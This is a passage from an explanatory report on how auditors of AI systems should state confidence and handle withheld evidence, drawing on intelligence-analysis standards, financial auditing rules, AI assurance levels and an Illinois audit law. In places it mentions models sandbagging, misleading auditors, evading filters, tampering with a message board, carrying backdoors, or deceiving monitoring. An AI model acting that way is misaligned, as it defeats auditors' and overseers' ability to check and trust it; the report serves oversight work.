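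Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether these distinctions matter to decision-makers. They surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College, which trains mid-career officers and officials. Each read proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the stated likelihood by 15 percentage points, as well as how much reliable evidence analysts had, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment. Participants then rated how much they agreed with four statements, including that leaders should approve the plan and that they should gather more information first.

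Likelihood and all three kinds of confidence each had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. The effect of the evidence's reliability on support for the plan itself narrowly missed significance. The table shows average support for gathering more information, on a seven-point scale.

| | More investigation could change the assessment | More investigation would not change it much |
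|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagreed | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts agreed | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Support for delay fell clearly only when analysts agreed and also expected to learn little more. A single label of "moderate confidence" would have hidden this combination.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three senses. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. The differences between ratings followed consistent patterns from question to question, which random answers would not have produced.

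These experiments are good evidence that people can understand the distinctions, even without training. They don't establish that people make better decisions as a result. Participants read short, clear descriptions of imaginary cases, and real reports rarely present uncertainty so clearly.

### How readers interpret the terms

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how well the public understands the ICD 203 scale. They asked 924 people to read eight statements from US intelligence reports and estimate the range of probabilities the writers meant. When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised this to only 39%, partly because fewer than half of those given the link opened it. Putting the numbers in brackets after the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised it to 66%.

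Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalised people for being precise. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would score only 60%, although that whole range lies within the official 55–80%. On their fairer measure, numbers in brackets still helped most, with an average score of 82%, compared with 60% for a link to the table and 51% for words alone.

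Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely". When Wintle and colleagues asked about the word on its own, the average best estimate was 22%, near the bottom of the official ICD 203 range of 20–45%. After the Hugging Face incident, METR judged it unlikely that agents had significantly tampered with their message board. If METR had been using the ICD 203 scale, "unlikely" could have meant a probability of up to 45%, about twice what an average reader would assume. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving the range in brackets each time the word is used.

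Low confidence should lead a reader to consider a wider range of probabilities. But Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that confidence terms did more to move people's estimates up or down than to change the range they considered. The 41 intelligence analysts in their study confused confidence with likelihood just as lay readers did.

In experiments reported in *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023), numerical ranges helped people interpret likelihood terms but not confidence levels. In an experiment with 510 people, explaining why the analyst was uncertain brought participants' support for a military operation more into line with the analyst's confidence. This fits Friedman and Zeckhauser's results, since their participants also read specific reasons for doubt rather than a confidence level. For readers of an audit, "the company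 chose the traces we read" is therefore likely to be more useful than "low confidence" alone.

Clear wording can't correct a bad estimate. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes a large survey in which officials estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. They were overconfident, whether civilian or military, American or not. There is little reason to expect AI auditors to do better without feedback, which is a good argument for adopting the British rule that judgments should be falsifiable. If auditors attach a likelihood and a date to each judgment, someone can later compare their predictions with what happened.

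### Applying the rules to AI audits

Most of the disclosure rules in ICD 203 apply to AI audits without change. A finding about the shop's assistant could read: "It is likely (55–80%) that fewer than one in 1,000 refunds in March broke the company's limit. We have low confidence in this judgment because the company chose the traces we read. We assumed those traces were typical. The complete payment records could show they were not."

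This wording also distinguishes a failure rate from the likelihood that a claim about that rate is true. "The assistant is unlikely to pay an improper refund" could mean that few refunds are improper, or that the auditor doubts there have been any.

The likelihood scale is too coarse for failure rates. Its lowest band is 1–5%, far above the rates that matter for a busy system, so an auditor with a random sample should report the upper bound as a number. The verbal scale is better suited to one-off claims that nobody can sample, such as whether an employee altered a log. (Some researchers also try to put numbers on confidence itself in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.)

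ICD 203 requires analysts to consider deception. In an AI audit, both the company and the model might mislead the auditor, who should assess the two possibilities separately. An independent count of traces could show that the company had withheld some, but not that the model was sandbagging.

The British requirement to keep a referenced version is useful when a company redacts the public report. The auditor can keep a complete version that links each finding to its evidence, if the confidentiality agreement allows it. A regulator or second auditor with the right access could then check the reasoning.

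Intelligence work is a weaker comparison for AI audits on the question of obtaining more evidence. In 2021, four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin for COVID-19 with low confidence, while one agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. CBS News' *Intelligence agencies unlikely to find origins of COVID-19 without cooperation from China* reports that the agencies did not expect to settle the question without new information or more help from China. Fortune (2025) reports that in January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence and without new intelligence.

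An AI company has usually agreed to the audit, so the auditor can ask for a missing artifact. The audit report should therefore prominently state how responsive its conclusion is to new information, meaning how much each missing item could change it. The report should also list what the auditor requested and what the company refused, so that readers can press the company for the items that matter most. If the auditor didn't request some useful evidence or didn't have time to examine it, the report should disclose that too, because otherwise readers might blame the company for those gaps.

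Relying on a company's consent also has a disadvantage, because the documents it provides can be more selective than stolen ones. Spies can sometimes obtain documents that the target never meant them to see.

Intelligence analysts also have less freedom than AI auditors to decline to answer. Under ICD 203, they should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, because a president may have to act even when the evidence is poor. People who rely on an AI audit can often wait. If the missing artifacts could easily reverse the conclusion, an auditor may serve them better by giving no conclusion and naming the artifacts needed to reach one.

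## How do financial auditors report when a client withholds evidence?

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair. Unlike intelligence analysts, they can decline to reach a conclusion, and they follow written rules about when missing evidence requires them to do so. An auditor of an AI system could borrow many of these rules, but some depend on features of accounts that AI systems lack.

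An auditor who is satisfied with a company's accounts gives an unmodified opinion, often called a "clean" one. IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (ISA 705), published by South Africa's audit regulator, covers the other outcomes. Auditors in many countries use this standard. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), a new Irish edition for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, has the same rule for choosing an opinion.

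### Choosing an opinion

The auditor's choice depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on how far the problem could extend.

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a material misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

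A qualified opinion means the accounts are fair "except for" a stated matter. An adverse opinion means they are not fair. A disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion. An error is material if it is large or important enough to matter to a reasonable person who relies on the accounts.

When evidence is missing, the auditor doesn't know what errors it would have revealed, and so has to judge the possible effects of errors that the audit might have missed. Under ISA 705, effects are pervasive if the auditor judges that any of these is true:

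- They are not confined to specific elements, accounts or items.
- They are confined to specific items, but those items make up, or could make up, a substantial proportion of the accounts.
- They concern a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding of the accounts.

ISA 705 includes a model report for each outcome. In the one for a qualified opinion, a group has bought a stake in a foreign company, but the auditor can't access that company's financial information, managers or auditors, so can't tell whether the group has correctly stated the value of its stake or its share of the company's profit. Any errors could be material but would affect only a few figures, so the auditor qualifies the opinion.

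In one sample report for a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor again can't speak to another company's managers or auditors, but this company is a joint venture that accounts for over 90% of the group's net assets. An error there could affect almost everything in the accounts, so the auditor disclaims an opinion. The obstacle is nearly the same as in the earlier case, but the outcome differs because more of the accounts depend on the missing evidence.

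Under ISA 705, being unable to carry out a planned check isn't a scope limitation if another procedure provides enough evidence, so the auditor doesn't have to modify the opinion because of it. If an auditor of a shop's AI assistant can't read its conversations, complete payment records could still support a clean conclusion about the size of refunds, but not about what the assistant told customers.

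ISA 705 also provides for a disclaimer when the auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but can't tell how they might interact. It describes such cases as extremely rare in financial audits, but they could be much more common in AI audits. For example, an auditor might test a model and a filter separately without learning whether the model can word a harmful reply so that the filter misses it.

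### When management imposes the limit

Evidence can be missing because a fire destroyed the records or because the company appointed the auditor too late to watch staff count the stock. ISA 705 requires extra steps when managers themselves restrict the audit after the auditor has accepted the job.

If the restriction is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must first ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the people who oversee management, usually the board, and look for other ways to get the evidence. If those fail and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the effects could be pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where this is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

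Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any misstatements that would have led to a modified opinion. The law or professional rules may also require the auditor to inform regulators or the company's owners. An auditor who has almost finished the audit may instead complete as much of it as possible, issue a disclaimer that explains the restriction, and then withdraw.

For most AI audits, a published disclaimer would be better than withdrawal. Many outside evaluators work under private contracts, and if one of them withdrew, the public might never learn that an audit had begun. A disclaimer would at least put the client's refusal to share evidence on record. Before starting work, the evaluator would need a contract that gives it the right to publish one.

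American auditors of listed companies follow a stricter rule. *AS 3105*, a standard from the board that oversees them (the PCAOB), states that they should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. Suppose the group with the foreign stake had forbidden the auditor to contact the foreign company. Under ISA 705, the auditor would still qualify the opinion if the possible errors were confined to that stake, but an auditor following AS 3105 who judged the restriction significant would ordinarily give no opinion.

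Auditors have good reason to treat a client's restriction more severely than an accidental gap in the evidence, because a client can choose to withhold the records that contain the errors. But the American rule gives a company less credit for opening most of its files, since one significant refusal can leave it with no audit opinion at all. The word "ordinarily" in the rule gives auditors some room to make exceptions.

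### Wording the exception

Under both standards, the exception in a qualified opinion must concern what might be wrong with the accounts. ISA 705 uses the wording "except for the possible effects of the matter", and the auditor explains the matter elsewhere in the report. AS 3105 rules out "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit" because this wording bases the exception on the restriction itself. Both standards also reject "subject to" as too weak.

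The same distinction would improve AI audit reports. An auditor who did not see the system prompt could write "except for the possible effects of any instruction in the system prompt to approve refunds above the limit" instead of "except that we did not see the system prompt." Readers would then learn what could be wrong with the system, rather than only what difficulties the auditor had.

In a disclaimer, the auditor writes "We were engaged to audit" instead of "We have audited", then states that they give no opinion and explains why. The auditor must also describe any other problems that would have required a modified opinion, so a company can't keep known errors out of the report by restricting evidence in another area.

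### Clean opinions on parts of the accounts

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not add a clean opinion on part of them in the same report. For example, if missing stock records lead to a disclaimer, the auditor can't also write that the cash balance is correct. Accountants call such partial conclusions piecemeal opinions. AS 3105 says they "tend to overshadow or contradict" the disclaimer.

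Under AS 3105, auditors who disclaim an opinion because of a scope limitation should not list the procedures they carried out. Under ISA 705, they should leave out the section on key audit matters, which covers the most significant issues in the audit, unless the law requires it. These details could make the financial statements seem more credible than they are.

The ban conflicts with grading each claim about an AI system separately. Suppose an auditor has the code and payment records for the shop's assistant but not the model's weights. The auditor might have high confidence that the assistant can't pay refunds to the wrong card, moderate confidence that few refunds exceed the limit, and no basis for a conclusion about hidden behaviours. If the report also disclaimed an opinion on whether the assistant was safe overall, the accounting rule would require the auditor to delete the first two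 findings, including the one most useful to a customer worried about misdirected refunds.

The ban makes more sense for accounts because their parts are closely linked. In one of the ISA 705 model reports, a company has overvalued its stock, and correcting this would change its cost of sales, tax, profit and shareholders' equity. Some claims about an AI system are linked in this way, but the card check, for example, doesn't depend on the model's weights. Someone auditing an AI system could therefore give a separate conclusion on any claim that would hold whatever the missing artifact contained, and decline to grade claims that depend on it.

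Auditing standards make some exceptions. ISA 705 allows an auditor to disclaim an opinion on a year's results and cash flows while giving a clean opinion on the company's financial position. Under AS 3105, a client may ask for an opinion on its balance sheet alone. This doesn't count as a scope limitation if the auditor has unrestricted access to the information behind the balance sheet and can apply every procedure the auditor considers necessary.

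Readers might still remember the encouraging grades and forget the disclaimer. An AI auditor can reduce this risk by putting the ungraded claims first and not averaging the grades into an overall score. It would be a mistake for the auditor to follow AS 3105's recommendation to leave out the procedures. Readers of a financial audit can look up what an audit normally involves, but AI audits vary so much that a list of procedures is often the only way to learn what the auditor did.

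### Reasonable and limited assurance

Financial auditors also distinguish two depths of work. A full audit provides reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor tests the evidence and gives a positive conclusion, such as that, in the auditor's opinion, the accounts "present fairly" the company's position.

A review provides limited assurance, which is markedly less than an audit provides. The accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't make sense. According to ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, the usual conclusion is that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the accounts are not presented fairly. The double negative makes clear that the accountant is reporting only that a modest amount of work turned up no warning signs.

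ISCA warns that a review may be unsuitable for complex businesses such as banks and insurers, because questions and analysis may not reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion enough. The same concern applies to AI developers, because staff can honestly describe how they intended a model to behave without knowing how it actually behaves.

"Nothing has come to our attention" is more informative than the similar "We found no evidence" because accountants use it in a standard kind of review, so readers have some idea of how hard the accountant looked. AI auditors who borrow the phrase should describe the work they did.

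Limited assurance is also the wrong label for a thorough audit with a large gap in its evidence. The term describes how much work the auditor planned, whereas a scope limitation means the auditor couldn't get evidence that the work required. Suppose an auditor plans a light review of the shop's assistant, based on interviews with engineers and monthly refund totals. If the company provides both, the auditor can give limited assurance without exception. If it refuses to provide the totals, even this light review has a scope limitation, which the auditor should disclose in the report.

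### Who acts on a disclaimer

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives companies a strong incentive to cooperate with their auditors. According to its staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), accounts don't meet SEC requirements if the auditor disclaims an opinion. They also fail if the auditor qualifies the opinion because evidence is missing, since the staff then conclude that the required audit "has not been performed".

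When the auditor of a company listed in the United States gives a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, SEC staff treat the company's filing as late, which can stop the company from using certain simplified forms to issue shares. They occasionally accept a qualified opinion, but the company has to get a waiver before it files. For these companies, the difference between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer therefore matters much less than the difference between either and a clean opinion. An auditor who asks for missing records can point out that the company can't file properly without them.

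By contrast, the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War (DoW), received its eighth consecutive disclaimer for the 2025 financial year, according to its inspector general's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (DoW OIG, 2026). That audit covered $4.65 trillion in reported assets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department also failed its audit for the 2026 financial year, The Straits Times reported that November in *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026).

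The department's main problem is poor records rather than refusal to provide evidence. For example, it had not entered some assets from its F-35 fighter programme in its official property records, and in 2025 it could not value the programme's spare parts and equipment.

The audits have had some effect. Auditors reported 427 fewer deficiencies in 2025 than in 2024. But they had reported 622 of the 2025 deficiencies every year since 2018. The DoW OIG also reported that 929 deficiencies had no date for a fix. Congress has required the department to obtain a clean opinion by the end of 2028, ten years after its first full audit. A listed company would face consequences for a disclaimer as soon as it filed its accounts.

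The Marine Corps, one part of the department, obtained a clean opinion in 2023 despite poor records and serious weaknesses in several internal controls, because auditors checked its transactions and assets directly instead of relying on those controls. The department is now extending this approach, and auditors plan to visit all its significant installations to count what is there. The approach is expensive and doesn't repair the weak controls, but an AI auditor who distrusts a company's account of its safeguards could likewise test them directly.

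The department's publicity also illustrates why accountants restrict piecemeal opinions. On the day the ninth result came out, the department announced that clean opinions would cover most of its assets for the first time. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026) puts the share at more than 56% of assets and over 90% of liabilities, including opinions that auditors were not due to give until early 2027. The article doesn't mention that the department as a whole had failed. The clean opinions don't break the rule, because they come from separate audits of parts of the department, but they can still overshadow the overall result.

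A disclaimer on an AI system would likewise have little effect unless a regulator, customer or insurer required a clean conclusion for something the company wanted. For example, a bank could refuse to buy an AI assistant without a clean conclusion.

### Where accounts and AI systems differ

Accountants also give assurance on non-financial subjects, as in SOC 2 reports and audits of large online platforms under EU law. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. Accountants' methods can work on these subjects, but they need agreed criteria and a clearly defined object.

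Companies make standardised claims in their accounts, and auditors can check those claims against accounting rules. Under the international standards, a misstatement is a difference between what a company reports and what its accounting rules require. If those rules require a company to value stock at the lower of its cost and what it could sell for, an auditor can calculate how far a figure is wrong. Nobody has comparable rules for "this model is safe", and AI companies don't yet make the standardised claims that Cotra thinks an audit needs. An AI auditor therefore can't judge whether missing evidence might conceal a material error, because there is no agreement on what would count as one.

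Accounts also cover a stated period and a finite set of figures, so an auditor can calculate that a joint venture represents 90% of net assets, but there is no equivalent calculation for how much of an AI system's safety depends on its weights. The first test of pervasiveness is more useful for AI audits. If a company withholds traces from one small feature, the possible problems may be confined to that feature. If it withholds the weights, a hidden behaviour could affect almost any claim about what the model will do.

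Percentages can also be misleading when a single failure would be catastrophic. If a model helped one user in ten million make a biological weapon, the failure rate would be tiny, but the failure would still be material. Under AS 3105, materiality doesn't depend entirely on size, but accountants seldom face such an extreme mismatch between the two.

Many AI safety claims also concern the future. Under AS 3105, a lack of conclusive evidence isn't a scope limitation if that evidence can't exist yet, as with the outcome of a lawsuit. The auditor then examines whether the evidence that should be available now supports management's estimate. If the evidence exists and the client withholds it, the auditor should consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. Similarly, an AI auditor should treat withheld traces from last month as a scope limitation, but shouldn't blame the company for lacking traces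 of what a model will do next year.

The financial auditing rules work best for narrow claims about the past. Suppose a shop claims that its assistant broke the written refund policy in fewer than 5% of its March conversations. The shop withholds 2% of the conversations, and the auditor reads a random sample of 3,000 of the rest and finds no violations. Even if every withheld conversation contained a violation, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate would be about 2.1%. The missing conversations could not plausibly make the claim false, so the auditor could give a clean conclusion under ISA 705.

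If the company had claimed a violation rate below 1%, violations in the withheld conversations alone could make the claim false. These possible violations would still be confined to an identifiable 2% of conversations, so a qualified conclusion would be appropriate: "In our opinion, except for the possible effects of violations in the conversations that the company withheld, the assistant broke the policy in fewer than 1% of its March conversations." If the company had withheld half the conversations, the gap would be pervasive and the auditor should disclaim an opinion.

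An AI auditor should therefore agree on a specific claim, a period and a tolerable failure rate before starting work. This lets the company propose only claims it expects to pass, so the report should state who chose the claims and name any obvious ones the company declined to have tested.

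## What do AI audit frameworks and laws say about missing access?

AI audit frameworks generally tie confidence in a conclusion to how much the auditor could examine. Laws and codes on outside assessment focus on what companies must hand over, and mostly do not specify what auditors should write if a company refuses.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more, works for longer and relies less on what the company says. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

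| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions of a system, with chains of thought; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; interviews across the company | $1 million or more |
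| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, a small team examines one system. The team can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, as well as basic failures in safeguards and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It can't find capabilities that take unusual skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, or anything the company deliberately hides. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who reports having queried a system for three weeks and "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".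 Stating the duration and kind of access makes this more informative than "we found no evidence" alone.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model it examines is the one customers use, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. It can find negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas it examines, but not secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, or problems outside its samples. The auditor might conclude that it reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment.

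At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default. The auditor can detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, provided the company keeps adequate records of its computing use. But the auditor still assumes the monitoring works as intended, and so could miss deception that compromises it. The auditor would typically conclude that they can see all major training runs and deployments, and that they have confirmed from computing records that there was no hidden run above an agreed size.

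AAL-4 is for situations where a company might devote great resources to cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest that verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China might require it. Several independently chosen teams would inspect buildings without warning, test chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but not completely new evasion methods. They might conclude that the company kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to get round the checks.

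In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. Even an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so an audit at that level is unlikely to settle doubts about the company's honesty.

### Access limits confidence

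Each level limits how confident an auditor can be. Even a very careful auditor with three weeks of black-box access can't rule out a secret training run, because its query results would look the same whether or not the run took place. More access doesn't guarantee more confidence, though. The blue team in the sandbagging game did badly even after retraining the models, and an auditor with AAL-3 access but poor methods wouldn't deserve AAL-3 confidence.

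The ceiling applies mainly to reassuring conclusions. A tester who gets a model to write working attack code through an ordinary query interface has shown that the model can write it, whatever the company withheld. Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They mostly give favourable examples because companies can usually fix problems before the auditor publishes. Missing evidence can still limit an unfavourable finding that goes beyond what the auditor saw. For example, a tester who worked with the filters switched off would need to see them in use before claiming that customers can get the same code.

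### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about the part it examined and still give readers a false impression of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

A company may run many systems besides its best-known one, such as internal research models and versions for particular customers. "Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking a riskier one. For example, an auditor might check a shop's customer-service assistant, which has strict refund limits, and miss the staff version, which has none.

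Configuration drift also causes abstraction errors, and the auditor may even have examined a test setup that never matched what customers use.

Safe components can also make an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of an agent that makes many tool calls over a long period. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even if the model has worrying capabilities. An auditor who tests only the model could therefore underestimate or overestimate the system's risk.

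An auditor may examine the security of the public product but not of the company behind it. If thieves copy a model's weights, they can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

Restricted access makes abstraction errors more likely because the company chooses which parts the auditor sees. To reduce the risk, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Few companies give the access this requires. But they also recommend that auditors list the assumptions under which the parts they examined represent the whole, which is possible at any level. The shop's auditor could write, "We tested the customer assistant. Our findings apply to the staff version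 only if it has the same model, prompt, tools and refund limits."

### One grade or several?

A single assurance level can misrepresent an audit in which some claims have much better support than others. METR's Hugging Face investigation, for example, fell short of AAL-1 because METR had six days and no queries to the main model. But METR had good evidence, including a random check, that its transcripts covered nearly all the relevant message-board activity. A low grade for the whole investigation would undervalue that conclusion, while a high grade would overstate how well METR could judge the model's general behavior.

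It is probably best to use the assurance level to describe the audit as a whole, and to grade each claim on its own evidence. A single grade for the whole audit makes some sense because the assurance levels largely measure how far an auditor depends on the company's honesty, and a company that lies about one thing may lie about others. A single grade is also convenient for a customer or regulator that wants to require a minimum standard. The reason to grade claims separately as well is that a lie about training data, for example, wouldn't weaken a finding that the auditor reached from bank records.

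A safety case argues for one broad claim by breaking it into many narrower ones, so it is well suited to this. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One claim further down is that if attackers use AI in a new type of attack, the developer will detect this and take its system offline within seven days. That claim depends on three others, to which Barrett and colleagues gave made-up probabilities:

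| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five more days | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one more day | 0.8 |

If the three claims are independent, the chance that all are true is their product:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1:

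1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3

This "sum of doubts" is the lowest probability consistent with the three figures. Barrett and colleagues write that it also assumes the claims are independent, but the lower bound holds whether or not they are.

Their full calculation has seven components because it includes four assumptions about whether the evidence and reasoning support each conclusion. With all seven, the product falls to 0.2, and the sum of doubts gives a negative number, which they round up to 0. A lower bound of 0 means that this method can't guarantee the claim any probability above 0, not that the claim is false. To reach 95% for the seven-day claim, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. The whole safety case has many more components, so each would need an even higher probability.

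### What a missing artifact does to the calculation

Suppose all three claims start at 0.95, which gives a product of about 0.86. The company then withholds its monitoring records, and the auditor can justify only 0.5 for the first claim:

0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.45

Because the argument depends on the weakly supported claim, the result couldn't exceed 0.5 even if the auditor became certain of the other two.

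The result is very different if only one of several safeguards has to work. Suppose either of two independent safeguards would stop an attack, and each has a 0.8 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. If the company withholds everything about one safeguard, the auditor can ignore that safeguard and still report a chance of at least 0.8. Barrett and colleagues give formulas only for arguments in which every claim must be true, but they suggest that separate lines of argument for the same claim could make high confidence easier to reach. The safeguards would have to be independent, though, and they may well fail together if one overworked team runs both.

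Barrett and colleagues have serious reservations about the numbers. The three claims in their example aren't really independent, because the same staff and budget may affect all of them. The methods also give a lower figure to an argument with more steps, even if each step is better justified. Assurance 2.0 lets people adjust the results by hand, but this makes the results subjective and hard to compare. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, advise caution with absolute figures and recommend using them mainly for less critical systems, which generally doesn't include frontier AI.

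The starting probabilities are another weak point, because they are often guesses about future events. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts who estimate each probability and revise it in rounds. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could repeat the same mistake every time.

They also use "confidence" for what intelligence analysts call likelihood. An auditor who reports these confidence figures should therefore state separately how good the evidence behind each one is.

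One part of Assurance 2.0 doesn't need numbers and is more useful when evidence is missing. It uses the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim. A claim with a defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, until someone refutes the defeater or assesses the remaining risk and accepts it.

If a company refuses to show its monitoring records, the auditor can't tell whether the monitoring works, so the seven-day claim is unsupported, and so is the main claim about cyber risk. But a claim on another branch, such as that the model gives ordinary attackers no extra help, may still be supported. To judge how far a gap extends, an auditor can mark each claim that needs the missing artifact and follow the argument upwards. If nearly every branch needs it, the gap is pervasive.

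### Reporting access without grading it

An auditor can also describe its access in detail and let readers decide how much confidence that access justifies. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for this. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the card, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

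Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations, and found that they often left out the details most relevant to missing evidence. Only 7 specified the auditors' access, computing resources or time, and none of these did so comprehensively. Only 3 gave any information about how the company selected the auditors, conflicts of interest or contract terms. None of the 20 stated what would make its findings obsolete. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only 2 called for reports to disclose auditors' access and resources.

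The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation. A report that nobody had reviewed would get full marks for the review item if it stated this and explained why. An audit card is therefore useful for judging a conclusion, but a company could publish a complete card for a poor audit. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that readers may be unable to check whether a card is accurate.

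*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time available. It then combines the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the previous level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including ones without safeguards; chains of thought | System prompt and tools; a list of safeguards and how well they perform; the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 working days |
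| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data; the probabilities behind outputs | Deployment settings; detailed methods for the company's tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; full control over how further training works | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

These levels describe what an evaluator received, not whether the evaluator's conclusions are correct. An evaluator who hasn't seen the system prompt falls short even of AL1. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, who had about a week, also fell short of AL1.

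Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may give an evaluator more access in some respects than in others. The evaluator should therefore report each respect separately, for example as "AL2 access to the model, AL1 information, five working days". Deeper access to the model can partly compensate for a short evaluation, because the probabilities behind each answer allow more precise estimates from fewer queries. But a backdoor may be very hard to detect through queries alone, even for an evaluator with the full training data.

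Researchers define access types differently, so an evaluator who writes "we had grey-box access" should also state exactly what that allowed. Casper and colleagues count further training of a model as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary further training as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues include the raw scores behind a model's words in the black-box access for AAL-1, but Charnock and colleagues classify them as grey-box.

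### Illinois: a right to materials

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of large AI developers. California and New York have broadly similar AI safety laws but don't require an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law covers Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

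The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

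The developer has to give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security measures, such as making the auditor work on its premises or restricting notes and copies, but the audit provisions contain no exemption that lets it withhold sensitive material. The phrase "reasonably necessary" is still open to interpretation. The Act also doesn't specify whether "materials" covers only documents about a model or also the chance to query it or examine its weights.

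The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, not whether the model is safe. The Act requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so a developer could pass with a weak framework that it followed carefully. Records of decisions and tests may matter more than model weights for judging compliance. If the framework requires a test for dangerous capabilities before each release, the auditor doesn't need access to the model to check whether the test took place, but would need it to repeat the test and find out whether the result was right.

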